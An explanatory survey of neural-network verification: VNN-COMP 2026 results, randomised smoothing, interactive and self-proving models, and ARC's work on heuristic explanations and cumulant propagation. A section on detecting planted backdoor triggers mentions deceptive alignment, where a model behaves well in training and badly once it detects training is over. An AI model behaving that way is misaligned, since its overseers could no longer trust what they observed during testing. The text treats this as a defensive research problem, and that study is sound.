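Thirteen tools competed in 2026. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, and time limits averaged 141 seconds per query. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 queries, or 94 per cent, proving 1,982 safe and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months using the AI coding agent Claude Code.

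| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 of 200 |
| Binarised traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 36 of 45 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 160 of 200 |
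| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 min on average | 18 of 18 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but the transformers contain more kinds of nonlinear operation, which are harder to bound. The VGG-16 queries also vary a lot, and some allow only one pixel to change. For the binarised networks, the tools found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 queries and proved none safe.

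The 94 per cent depends on the choice of benchmarks, so it does not estimate the chance of verifying a typical network. Almost a third of the queries come from safeNLP, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Excluding that benchmark lowers the figure to 91 per cent. But the designers of the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks made them harder by removing queries that simple bounds could settle. The mix of benchmarks also changes from year to year. In 2025 α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 queries, but on 16 benchmarks, so the two totals are not comparable.

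The SAT ReLU benchmark uses the kind of network that appears in the NP-hardness proofs. Its 100 networks encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, and half of the formulas are satisfiable. Four tools solved all 100, although a formula with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ possible assignments. So networks of this kind can be easy to verify at this size, which is consistent with NP-hardness because it concerns the worst case.

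α,β-CROWN and several other general-purpose tools solved all 32 queries about two-level lattice networks, the class for which Ferlez and Shoukry designed a specialized polynomial-time algorithm. The networks in these queries have only two inputs.

Case splitting accounts for much of this success. A deliberately basic tool called SuperSimple runs an attack and then computes bounds with adjustable slopes, but never splits cases. It found 1,007 counterexamples, nearly as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs of safety. It also ran without a GPU, so the lack of splitting may not explain the whole difference.

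### Wrong answers

A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. The right answer to most queries is unknown, so the organisers use counterexamples to identify wrong answers. A tool that answers "unsafe" must supply a counterexample, and if it is valid, every tool that answered "safe" to that query was wrong.

By this test, α,β-CROWN made one error in 2026, and Vibecheck and PyRAT made none. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, made 94. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples as well as false claims of safety. A new tool, Agate, made 955 errors, and its developer partly blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples.

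But the test cannot expose a false "safe" if no tool finds the counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT returned "safe" for all 200 queries, while no other tool solved more than 123. The benchmark's designers had removed most of the queries with counterexamples, and they warn that it may therefore not reveal unsound verifiers. The competition gives no way to tell whether ACT is right. Another benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN's only error was on this benchmark.

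Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, also found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. They therefore scored the 2025 results both with and without accepting counterexamples that missed the limit by up to a millionth. Accepting these raised the number of wrong answers from 62 to 495, because they contradicted more claims of safety. Most of the 495 came from SobolBox, a tool that relies on sampling and is not claimed to be sound. In 2026 the organisers counted a counterexample against other tools only if it was valid without any tolerance.

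A more thorough remedy is for every verifier to output a checkable proof, as some already do. *TorchLean* (2026) describes a Lean framework that supports certificates in the style of α,β-CROWN, which list the bounds and slopes used for each neuron. The competition's organisers hope to eventually require proofs for every "safe" answer.

### Using more than one GPU

Verifiers usually keep the whole network and all the bounds in one GPU's memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of spreading them over two GPUs, with techniques used to train large models.

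The first method splits the matrices and the calculations. The largest network tested this way had 4,096 inputs and a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, or about a billion weights. The memory needed on each GPU fell from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. The resulting bounds are sound but incomplete, and the experiment measured memory use but did not try to decide whether a difficult property held. For deeper networks, the method uses plain intervals for some neurons, which makes the bounds much looser. On a six-layer digit classifier, the bounds were off by as much as 792.

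The second method splits only the storage of the weights. Each GPU keeps half of every weight matrix and assembles the full matrix just before using it. The bounds are identical to those from a single GPU, and peak memory on wide networks fell by 34 to 39 per cent. This method also works with branch and bound. It produced a proof for a CIFAR-100 classifier, although the first round of bounds was enough, so the verifier never had to branch.

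During branch and bound, memory fills up with slopes, which the verifier stores separately for every neuron in every case it is considering. For the digit classifier, the slopes took up about 1.5 gigabytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for the weights. Spreading the slopes over several GPUs is the obvious next step, but it would not reduce the number of cases.

### Why some networks are easier than others

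As the 2ᵏ bound suggests, the number of neurons that can switch matters more than the total. A benchmark generator called Relusplitter exploits this to make queries harder without changing what the network computes. A neuron that is always active passes on its input z unchanged, and two neurons that both switch at z = c can do the same job:

z = ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) + c

Replacing stable neurons with switching ones makes verification harder, even if the network's function and the specification stay the same. But α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still solved all 120 queries in a benchmark that includes both original and modified networks, while PyRAT solved 78 per cent.

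Training also affects how hard a network is to verify. According to Salman and colleagues, Tjeng and colleagues found in 2019 that exact verification was fast for networks trained with a convex relaxation but much slower for normally trained ones. In the same year, Xiao and colleagues trained networks specifically to speed up exact verification, but these networks lost some performance.

More recent networks trained for provable robustness are not always easy to verify. For one of the 2026 benchmarks, α,β-CROWN ran 10,000 queries on each of six such image classifiers, with a generous limit of 1,000 seconds per query. It failed to settle 2,994 of the 60,000 queries, or 5 per cent. The table shows the four networks trained on CIFAR-10, where every pixel may change by up to ε.

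| ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| 8/255 | standard width | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |

At ε = 2/255 the wide network appears less robust than the standard one, but the timeouts make this uncertain. If every image that timed out were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6 per cent and the standard one 72.6 per cent. The verifier's speed therefore limits both what researchers can learn about these networks and what they can guarantee.

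### The gap to language models

The largest network in the 2026 competition has 138 million parameters. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2025, has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, has only 124 million, but it is still too hard to verify as a whole.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) proves bounds for individual layers of GPT-2 and of open models with one to two billion parameters. The bounds limit how far the outputs of a more readable substitute network can differ from those of the original layer on a small region of inputs. Extending such results to the whole model would require showing that each block's outputs always stay inside the region assumed for the next block. The regions are still too small for that, by a factor of about five at GPT-2's sixth layer.

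Standard bounds also become very loose on language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports that, on the first layer of GPT-2, CROWN certified 0.2 per cent of one type of query, plain intervals certified 8.5 per cent, and a method that works directly with the products inside the attention mechanism certified 85.4 per cent. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), which deals with sequences of unlimited length, uses only two-layer models of width 64, none of them pretrained.

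The properties also differ. Most competition queries involve a fixed number of inputs that each vary within a small range, whereas a language model accepts any sequence of tokens (words and word fragments). *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that the number of sequences grows exponentially with length, and that a sound verifier that can only run the model must try them all in the worst case. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of length 20. A verifier that uses the weights might avoid this, but it would need a compact description of the permitted prompts.

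The safeNLP benchmark avoids the problem by verifying only a small part of the system. A language model helps turn each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small classifier uses those numbers to detect, for example, whether the user is asking if they are talking to a robot. The specification is a box containing the numbers for a sentence's known rephrasings. A proof covers the classifier's behaviour everywhere in that box, but not the language model or any new rephrasing whose numbers fall outside the box.

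## What becomes feasible if the check may err with small probability?

Exact verifiers cannot handle a whole language model. If we accept a small chance of error, we can replace much of the exact computation with random sampling, which only requires running the network. The number of runs does not depend on how many weights or layers the network has. But the guarantees are narrower. Some cover only typical inputs, and others cover a modified version of the network or one answer at a time.

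### Random testing

Suppose a network violates its specification on a fraction p of the inputs from some distribution. The chance that N independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)^N, which is at most e^(−pN). If p is 3/N or more, that chance is below 5 per cent. So if N tests find no failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/N. Showing with this confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests, or 50 minutes at a thousand tests per second.

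Extra confidence is cheap, but a lower failure rate is not. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9999 per cent takes 13.8 million tests instead of 3 million, whereas a limit of one failure in a billion takes 3 billion. (The next section considers whether estimates computed from the weights can do better.)

Such a bound does not protect against an adversary who chooses the input. In the running example, the network computes |x|, and we draw its inputs uniformly from [−1, 1]. Suppose the specification is f(x) ≤ 1 − 10⁻⁹. A random input violates it with probability one in a billion, so 3 million tests will almost certainly all pass, and we would correctly conclude that the failure rate is below one in a million. But an adversary can enter x = 1, which violates the specification.

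A change in the input distribution can also invalidate the bound. If no input becomes more than ten times as likely, the failure rate rises at most tenfold. But if users start sending kinds of input that the tests almost never included, the tests don't bound the new failure rate.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing is a sampling method that does withstand an adversary. The verifier generates the random noise it adds to an input, so the adversary cannot change the noise distribution. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, improving on earlier guarantees by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues.

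The method turns any classifier f into a smoothed classifier g. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of an input x. The smoothed label g(x) is the one that f is most likely to give the noisy input. Let p_A be the probability of that label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then g gives the same label to every input within a straight-line distance R of x, where

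R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. If σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.326 and −2.326, so

R = 0.25 × 4.652 ≈ 1.16

The proof finds the worst possible f. Suppose there are two labels, A and B, and an adversary moves the input from x to x + δ. The cloud of noisy inputs moves with it. We know only that f labels 99 per cent of the original cloud A. The worst f assigns A to the points that the move makes relatively less likely, because this lowers A's probability the most. For Gaussian noise, how much more or less likely a point becomes depends only on its position along the direction of δ. So the worst f has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the side containing x. For 99 per cent of the original cloud to lie on that side, the boundary must be 2.326σ,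 or 1.16, away from x. A keeps its majority until the centre of the cloud crosses the boundary, which takes a move of 1.16.

Since this worst case is an ordinary linear classifier, no larger radius is possible if p_A and p_B are all we know about f.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They run f on 100 noisy copies of the image to guess the top label, then on 100,000 more to find a lower bound on p_A, and use 1 minus that bound as an upper bound on p_B. The chance of certifying too large a radius is at most 0.1 per cent per image, and it comes only from the verifier's sampling. If the radius is correct, the guarantee covers every change within it, including the one an adversary would pick.

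The theorem assumes nothing about f, and the method uses only f's outputs. In 2019 the method could certify a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in 110 seconds per image. The certified accuracy was 49 per cent at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3. If pixel values range from 0 to 1, a change of distance 1 can move one value from 0 to 1, or 1,000 values by about 3 per cent of the brightness range each.

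Certifying a large radius takes many copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the certified radius is only about 3.8σ, and a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million copies.

The certificate covers g, not f, so a system that relies on it has to run f on several noisy copies of the input for every answer. Answering takes far fewer copies than certifying. With 100 copies, an ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per answer and abstained on 12 per cent of images because no label had a clear enough lead. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1 per cent. An adversary can raise the abstention rate even where the certificate is valid.

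### High dimensions, and where smoothing stands now

Gaussian smoothing certifies a ball in straight-line distance, but most work on image robustness limits the change to each pixel value (L∞). Changing each of d pixel values by up to ε can move an image a straight-line distance of ε√d. An ImageNet picture at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so for ε = 8/255 this distance is about 12.2. Certifying that radius with 100,000 samples would require σ to be at least 3.2, more than three times the full brightness range. In the 2019 experiments, accuracy on unmodified images had already fallen to 44 per cent at σ = 1.

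Cohen and colleagues point out that high-resolution images stay recognisable under more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry much the same information. If we enlarge an image fourfold in each direction, averaging blocks of 16 pixels cuts the noise by a factor of four, so σ can be four times as large. But ε√d also grows by a factor of four, so the change allowed per pixel stays the same.

*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes a line of negative results about smoothing, which suggests that other noise distributions may not avoid the problem. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cites a paper titled "Random smoothing might be unable to certify ℓ∞ robustness for high-dimensional images".

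For straight-line distance, smoothing has improved a good deal since 2019. Ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues had to train theirs on such images. The leading approach now puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary pretrained classifier. The denoiser is a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise step by step, but here it removes all the noise in one step. The certificate still holds because the theorem applies to any f, including the denoiser and classifier combined.

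Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that this one-step denoiser misjudges the noise, and its output can be far from the clean image. They searched for the noise that caused the most damaging errors and trained the classifier on the results. This gave the best certified accuracy to date on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

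Smoothing's main drawback is still the number of runs it needs. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes smoothing as the state of the art for certifying large networks, but reports that it typically needs tens or hundreds of thousands of samples. It also notes that the technique was designed for classification, which limits its use on models that write text. Lipschitz networks need only one run per certificate, with no chance of error. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) improved on earlier Lipschitz networks by up to 8 per cent on ImageNet at a radius of 1, using the billion-parameter design in *LipNeXt*. Smoothing's advantage in scale has therefore shrunk, though it can still certify networks that were not designed for certification.

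### Proving that a trained model is good enough

Suppose a client pays a company to train a model on data the client cannot afford to collect. The client can estimate the model's error rate by testing it on a few random examples. But if the error rate is 15 per cent, the test doesn't show whether that is close to the best possible or the company did a poor job. To find out without help, the client might need almost as much data as the company used.

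In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier with limited resources, and the verifier must reject false claims with high probability whatever the prover does. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues applied this idea to the client's problem in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). The prover sends a model and evidence that no other model in an agreed class has a much lower error rate. The verifier checks both using its own random examples.

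The simplest class contains models that compare one number with a threshold. Say the number is a blood measurement between 0 and 1, and the model predicts "ill" at or above the threshold. The prover might claim that 15 per cent of all patients are ill with a measurement below 0.4, and another 15 per cent are healthy with a measurement above 0.6. If a threshold correctly labels even one patient in the first group, it is below 0.4, so it mislabels everyone in the second group. Otherwise it mislabels everyone in the first. Either way, the threshold gets at least 15 per cent of patients wrong. The verifier only has to check the sizes of the two groups, and a fixed number of random patients is enough for that.

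A larger class divides the measurements into d ranges, each with its own threshold. Learning such a model takes a number of examples proportional to d. The verifier receives d pairs of groups but can check all their sizes together with about √d examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. It can then conclude that the model's error rate is at most about twice the best in the class. Without a prover, even estimating the best error rate would take nearly d examples.

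The verifier can also need a weaker kind of data than the prover. For functions that are sums of a few simple parity terms, the prover can ask for the label of any input, while the verifier sees only randomly chosen examples. The verifier tells the prover which labels to ask for and mixes in inputs whose labels it already knows, so it can catch a prover that lies. Learning these functions from random examples alone is widely believed to be hard.

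But Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a class for which checking takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor. Later work, including *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024), gives protocols for more classes of Boolean functions. All these classes are much simpler than modern neural networks. The guarantee also covers only the average error on one distribution, so, like random testing, it is weak when an adversary picks the inputs.

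### Models that prove their own answers

A proof about a single answer avoids that weakness. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to output an answer and then prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is right. The program rejects wrong answers with high probability for every input and every model, including one built to get wrong answers accepted. The trained model has only an average-case guarantee, which is that it produces a right answer with an acceptable proof for most inputs from some distribution. If the distribution changes or an adversary picks the input, the model may fail to prove its answer, but the program still rejects wrong answers with high probability.

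They tested this on greatest common divisors. For 84 and 36, the model should output 12 together with the numbers 1 and −2, because

1 × 84 + (−2) × 36 = 12

The program checks this equation and that 12 divides both 84 and 36. Any number that divides both must also divide the left-hand side, and therefore 12, so no common divisor is larger. The check takes a few multiplications and divisions and cannot err.

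A small language-model-style network with 6.3 million parameters learned to give the right divisor for 99.8 per cent of pairs of numbers up to 10,000, without proving its answers. The table shows the results when it also had to prove them.

| Training | Right answers | Right answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning from the program's verdicts | 98.9% | 78.3% |
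| Accepted proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

A computer can find greatest common divisors quickly without a network, so this experiment only shows that a network can learn to produce proofs. The method is more useful for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Amit and colleagues note that systems that write proofs in Lean also fit the definition, since the Lean checker acts as the verification program.

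The verification work depends on the problem, not on the size of the network. But someone has to define precisely what counts as a right answer and write a sound program to check it. The method also currently needs a separately trained model for each task.

### Detecting a planted trigger

Random testing is of little use against a backdoor, because an attacker can make the trigger extremely rare. As Wurm showed, deciding whether a network contains a trigger at all can be harder than ordinary verification. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, consider an easier task, which is to decide whether one particular input is a trigger when it arrives. They define the task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

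1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a clean function f from a known class.
2. A random draw from that distribution fixes the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability ½, and has to tell which.

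The defender can see the whole function it receives. The class's VC dimension d is the largest number of points to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of labels. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is 1 minus a constant times dε, or ½ if that is larger. Near-certain detection is therefore possible exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

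Detection fails at ε = 1/d. Suppose the inputs are uniform over d points that can have any combination of labels. The attacker labels the points at random to get f, then flips the label of x* to get f*. Since f* is also a random labelling, the defender can only guess.

When ε is much smaller, the defender can use the function it received to train a replacement. Suppose d = 1,000 and ε is one in a million. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the received function, and learns a new function from them. There is at most a 20 per cent chance that this sample contains any input where f and f* differ. If it contains none, all its labels are clean, and the new function predicts the clean label of a random point with an error rate of at most 0.5 per cent. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote of the new functions on the input being checked.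 If the vote differs from the received function's output, the input is probably a trigger. With enough repetitions, the defender loses the game at most about 1.5 per cent of the time.

The learning algorithm in the general proof takes exponential time. If the class has a polynomial-time algorithm that learns accurate functions from random examples, the same defence runs in polynomial time. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all polynomial-size circuits, because some of them can hide a planted behaviour completely.

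The theorem depends on the trigger being random. If the attacker could choose the trigger before choosing the clean function, it could make the clean and backdoored cases look the same. Christiano and colleagues stress that this assumption fails for deceptive alignment, the case that motivates their work, in which a model behaves well in training and badly when it detects that training is over. There, the bad behaviour arises from training itself, not from an attacker with a random trigger, so a defence that trains a replacement model might reproduce it.

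They see more promise in defences that examine how the function computes its answer, and they prove that one such defence works for decision trees with uniformly random input bits. A decision tree reads one bit at each branching until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A leaf at depth k receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. The defence flags any input that reaches a very deep leaf.

Suppose x* reaches depth a in the clean tree and depth b in the backdoored one. The trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, and these inputs make up at least 2^−(a+b) of all inputs. If ε is 10⁻¹², a + b must be at least 40, so at least one of the leaves has depth 20 or more. In a clean tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches depth 20 less than 0.1 per cent of the time. The deep leaf is therefore almost always in the backdoored tree, and the defender finds it by running the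 tree once on x*.

Extending this to Boolean formulas is harder. Thomas Read found a backdoored formula that defeats a check for AND and OR gates that receive an unusual combination of inputs. The formula is wrong on only one of its 2ⁿ inputs, yet every gate receives every combination of inputs at least an eighth of the time. Rewriting the formula in a simpler equivalent form exposes the trigger. The paper leaves open whether an efficient defence works for all polynomial-size formulas.

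## Can a network's average behaviour be computed from its weights without running it?

For a wide network with random weights, a calculation on the weights can estimate the average output with far less computation than sampling. A theorem from May 2026 guarantees this on average over networks, but not for any particular one. Nobody has a comparable method for trained networks in general.

Most of this research comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Paul Christiano founded. Christiano and his colleague Jacob Hilton also worked on the backdoor theorems, which gave reason to prefer defences that examine how a function computes its answer.

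### Why ARC gave up on proofs

ARC wants to know whether a network will behave dangerously in situations that nobody has tested. A proof would answer this, but ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* calls proofs about large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. A proof has to account for every way parts of the network might interact, even if most interactions have no real effect on the behaviour in question. Each interaction adds an error term that has to be counted at its worst-case value, so the final bound becomes very loose.

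A second difficulty is that many facts seem to hold because there is no pattern, which is hard to prove. For example, no one has proved that each digit makes up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, though mathematicians generally believe it because nothing about π seems to favour one digit over another.

ARC therefore turned to what it calls heuristic explanations, which give a best guess by treating the parts of a system as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. For π, the best guess is that each digit appears one tenth of the time. Unlike a proof, a heuristic explanation can be revised if someone finds more structure. ARC tried the approach on a small network trained to pick the largest of several numbers. ARC's estimates of the network's accuracy were much closer to the truth than the lower bounds other researchers had proved.

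ARC compares explanations by counting bits of surprise. Its example is a circuit with eight input bits that always outputs "true". With no explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs is like a coin toss that came up "true", so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR gate, which outputs "true" for three-quarters of random inputs. Stating this takes one bit and lowers the total to about 107. One half of the circuit also computes the exact opposite of the other half, so joining them with "or" always gives "true". Describing that pattern takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise, because it amounts to a proof.

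### Three one-in-a-million conditions

ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how much sampling we can avoid by understanding structure. Suppose a program called a catastrophe detector flags a model's catastrophic outputs, and we want to know how often a random input leads to one. We study the detector and find that it flags an output only if three conditions all hold. We then study the model and find that the three conditions are independent, and that each holds for one input in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is therefore 10⁻¹⁸.

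Finding this by brute force would take about 10¹⁸ samples, or more than 30 million years at a thousand samples per second. If we know the structure, we can estimate the probability of each of the three conditions separately, with about a million samples each, and multiply the results. That takes about 3 × 10⁶ samples, or 50 minutes.

A million samples will contain each condition only about once, so this gives a rough order of magnitude. The answer also depends heavily on the conditions being independent. If two of them always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻¹², a million times higher.

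ARC expects the structure of real networks to be much more complicated than this. It imagines an explanation in some formal language, perhaps as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable to people. An algorithm would use this explanation to estimate the network's behaviour.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such explanations always exist and are good enough to compete with sampling. It states that for every architecture there is an estimator G, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation π of at most proportional length, such that for every tolerance ε > 0:

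1. G takes no longer than about 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. G's squared error is at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, which is the expected squared error from averaging 1/ε² random samples.
3. G is mechanistic.

This has a loophole, because π could contain the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input, the context c. G must estimate the network's average output given a randomly chosen c, and its error is averaged over all contexts. There are far too many contexts for π to list every answer.

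An explanation is only useful if it can be found, so ARC also has a "train and explain" version. For every training algorithm, there should be an explaining algorithm that is given the same random choices, takes at most about as long, and produces the explanation π. If explaining a network took as long as training it, the total computation would double, which ARC considers well worth it to avoid a catastrophe.

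The principle isn't fully formal because ARC has no definition of "mechanistic". This gap is serious because ordinary sampling satisfies the first two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the third. As a working rule, ARC treats an estimator as mechanistic if it never relies on the assumption that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

For example, suppose a network reads 20 bits, and a rough argument suggests that its average output is 0. We run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time. A sampling estimator would return 1, while a mechanistic one would still use 0 for the inputs it hadn't checked and return 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001. If the network does always output 1, the mechanistic estimator needs an explanation of why before it can return the right average. So a mechanistic estimator may run the network, even on random inputs, but it may not extrapolate from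 the results.

ARC requires only that G match sampling, because some of a network's behaviour may have no pattern to exploit. If the output depends on 1,024 effectively random cases and there is time to check 512, a mechanistic estimate will be only slightly better than a sampled one. ARC hopes that an estimator that always does at least as well as sampling would do much better on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

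### The no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that explanations exist comes from mathematics. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that any apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π, for instance, one would expect to find out why.

ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. Every gate in such a circuit can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. The circuit maps 3n bits to 3n bits, and the coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

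For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Yet some circuits produce none for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns ten final zeros into ten final ones.

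ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time verifier V that takes a circuit and a proposed explanation and has two properties:

- For every circuit with the coincidence, V accepts some explanation of polynomial length.
- For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, V accepts no explanation at all.

An earlier version used circuits that always output 1. That made the problem too easy, because V could ignore the explanation and test a few random inputs. In the reversible version, the inputs that break the coincidence can be too rare for V to find by random testing.

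The conjecture resembles NP = coNP but is weaker. Given any ordinary circuit D with n input bits, one can build a reversible circuit that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z, and flips every bit of z unless D(x) = 1. This circuit has the coincidence exactly when D never outputs 1, and deciding whether D ever outputs 1 is a standard NP-complete problem. So if V had to reject every circuit without the coincidence, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists expect to be false. ARC lets V make mistakes on at most 1 per cent of random circuits, so the conjecture could be true even if some circuits with the coincidence have no short proof of it.

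In 2025 John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson proposed wide random neural networks as a baseline for the conjecture, in place of reversible circuits. The baseline requires a network whose outputs on different inputs are nearly independent. Ordinary ReLU networks don't qualify, because ReLU's outputs are never negative. A wide random ReLU layer maps two perpendicular inputs to outputs about 71 degrees apart, and further layers shrink the angle. Subtracting ReLU's average value, about 0.4, from each neuron's output solves the problem. Tanh already averages zero, so it needs no correction.

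ARC says it would like to know if the conjecture is false. It might then lose confidence that neural networks are explainable in its sense and move to a new research direction. If the conjecture failed only because of its wording, ARC would revise the statement instead.

### How cumulant propagation works

Random weights contain no structure beyond chance, so an estimator for random networks should not need an explanation. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their networks have L hidden layers, the same width n throughout, and no biases. The weights are independent normal random variables with mean 0 and variance 2/n, and the input coordinates are independent standard normal variables. The task is to estimate the average of each output over these inputs, given the weights of one such network.

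The mean output of the running example is easy to compute from its weights. If x is a standard normal variable, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each have a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. The network's mean output is the sum of these two means, about 0.798.

A second hidden layer makes the problem harder. Suppose the two neurons output h₁ and h₂, and a neuron in the second layer computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1). The mean of that neuron's output depends on how h₁ and h₂ vary together, so their separate means aren't enough to compute it.

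Cumulants are numbers that describe such joint behaviour. First-order cumulants are means, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is. Every cumulant from the third order up is zero for a normal distribution, so these higher-order cumulants describe how far a distribution is from normal. The table shows how the estimate for the new neuron improves as we keep more cumulants.

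| Cumulants of h₁ and h₂ used | Estimated mean of the new neuron |
|---|---|
| Means and variances only | 0.238 |
| Also the covariance | 0.153 |
| Also the third order | 0.165 |
| Exact answer | 0.167 |

The first estimate is much too high because h₁ and h₂ are never positive together. Their covariance is −0.159, and ignoring it nearly doubles the estimated variance of their sum.

Cumulant propagation does this for a whole network, keeping cumulants up to some order K:

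1. Start with the inputs. Each coordinate has variance 1, and every other cumulant is 0.
2. At each weight matrix W, update the cumulants. The vector of means m becomes Wm, the covariance matrix C becomes WCWᵀ, and the higher orders follow the same pattern. This step adds no error.
3. At each activation function, replace the function with a polynomial, the first few terms of its Hermite expansion. This is the best polynomial of its degree for a normally distributed input with the neuron's estimated mean and variance. Then use a formula to compute the cumulants of the neurons' outputs, leaving out the smaller terms.
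4. After the last layer, return the estimated means.

The errors come from the third step. If the inputs to two neurons are jointly normal with covariance c, the covariance of their outputs is a sum of terms proportional to c, c², c³ and so on. For two different neurons in a network of width 256, c is typically around 1/16, so the later terms contribute little. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which does not shrink as the network gets wider, so dropping the later terms in that case leaves an error that extra width does not reduce.

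Wu and colleagues therefore separately treat cumulants in which a neuron appears more than once, using expansions of powers of the activation function. For K = 2, this means computing each neuron's output variance exactly for a normal input. If K is odd, they also keep a single number, a sum over the cumulants of order K + 1 in which neurons appear in pairs. When they removed both corrections, the error no longer fell as the width increased.

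### The theorems of May 2026

Sampling to a squared error of order ε² takes 1/ε² runs of the network. Each run takes about n² steps for a network of width n and fixed depth, so the total is of order n²/ε². Wu and colleagues proved two theorems comparing their estimator with sampling. Both assume fixed depth, polynomial activation functions, and an ε that shrinks no faster than some fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

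- The estimator achieves a squared error of order ε² in time of order n²/ε², the same as sampling.
- If ε² is at most of order 1/n², a faster version takes time of order n/ε², which beats sampling by a factor of n.

The method saves computation because keeping cumulants up to order K reduces the squared error to order 1/n^K. The basic version needs about n^(K+1) steps, because it multiplies a table of n^K cumulants by the weight matrix. When K is at least 3, compressing the table to n^(K−1) entries reduces the number of steps to about n^K.

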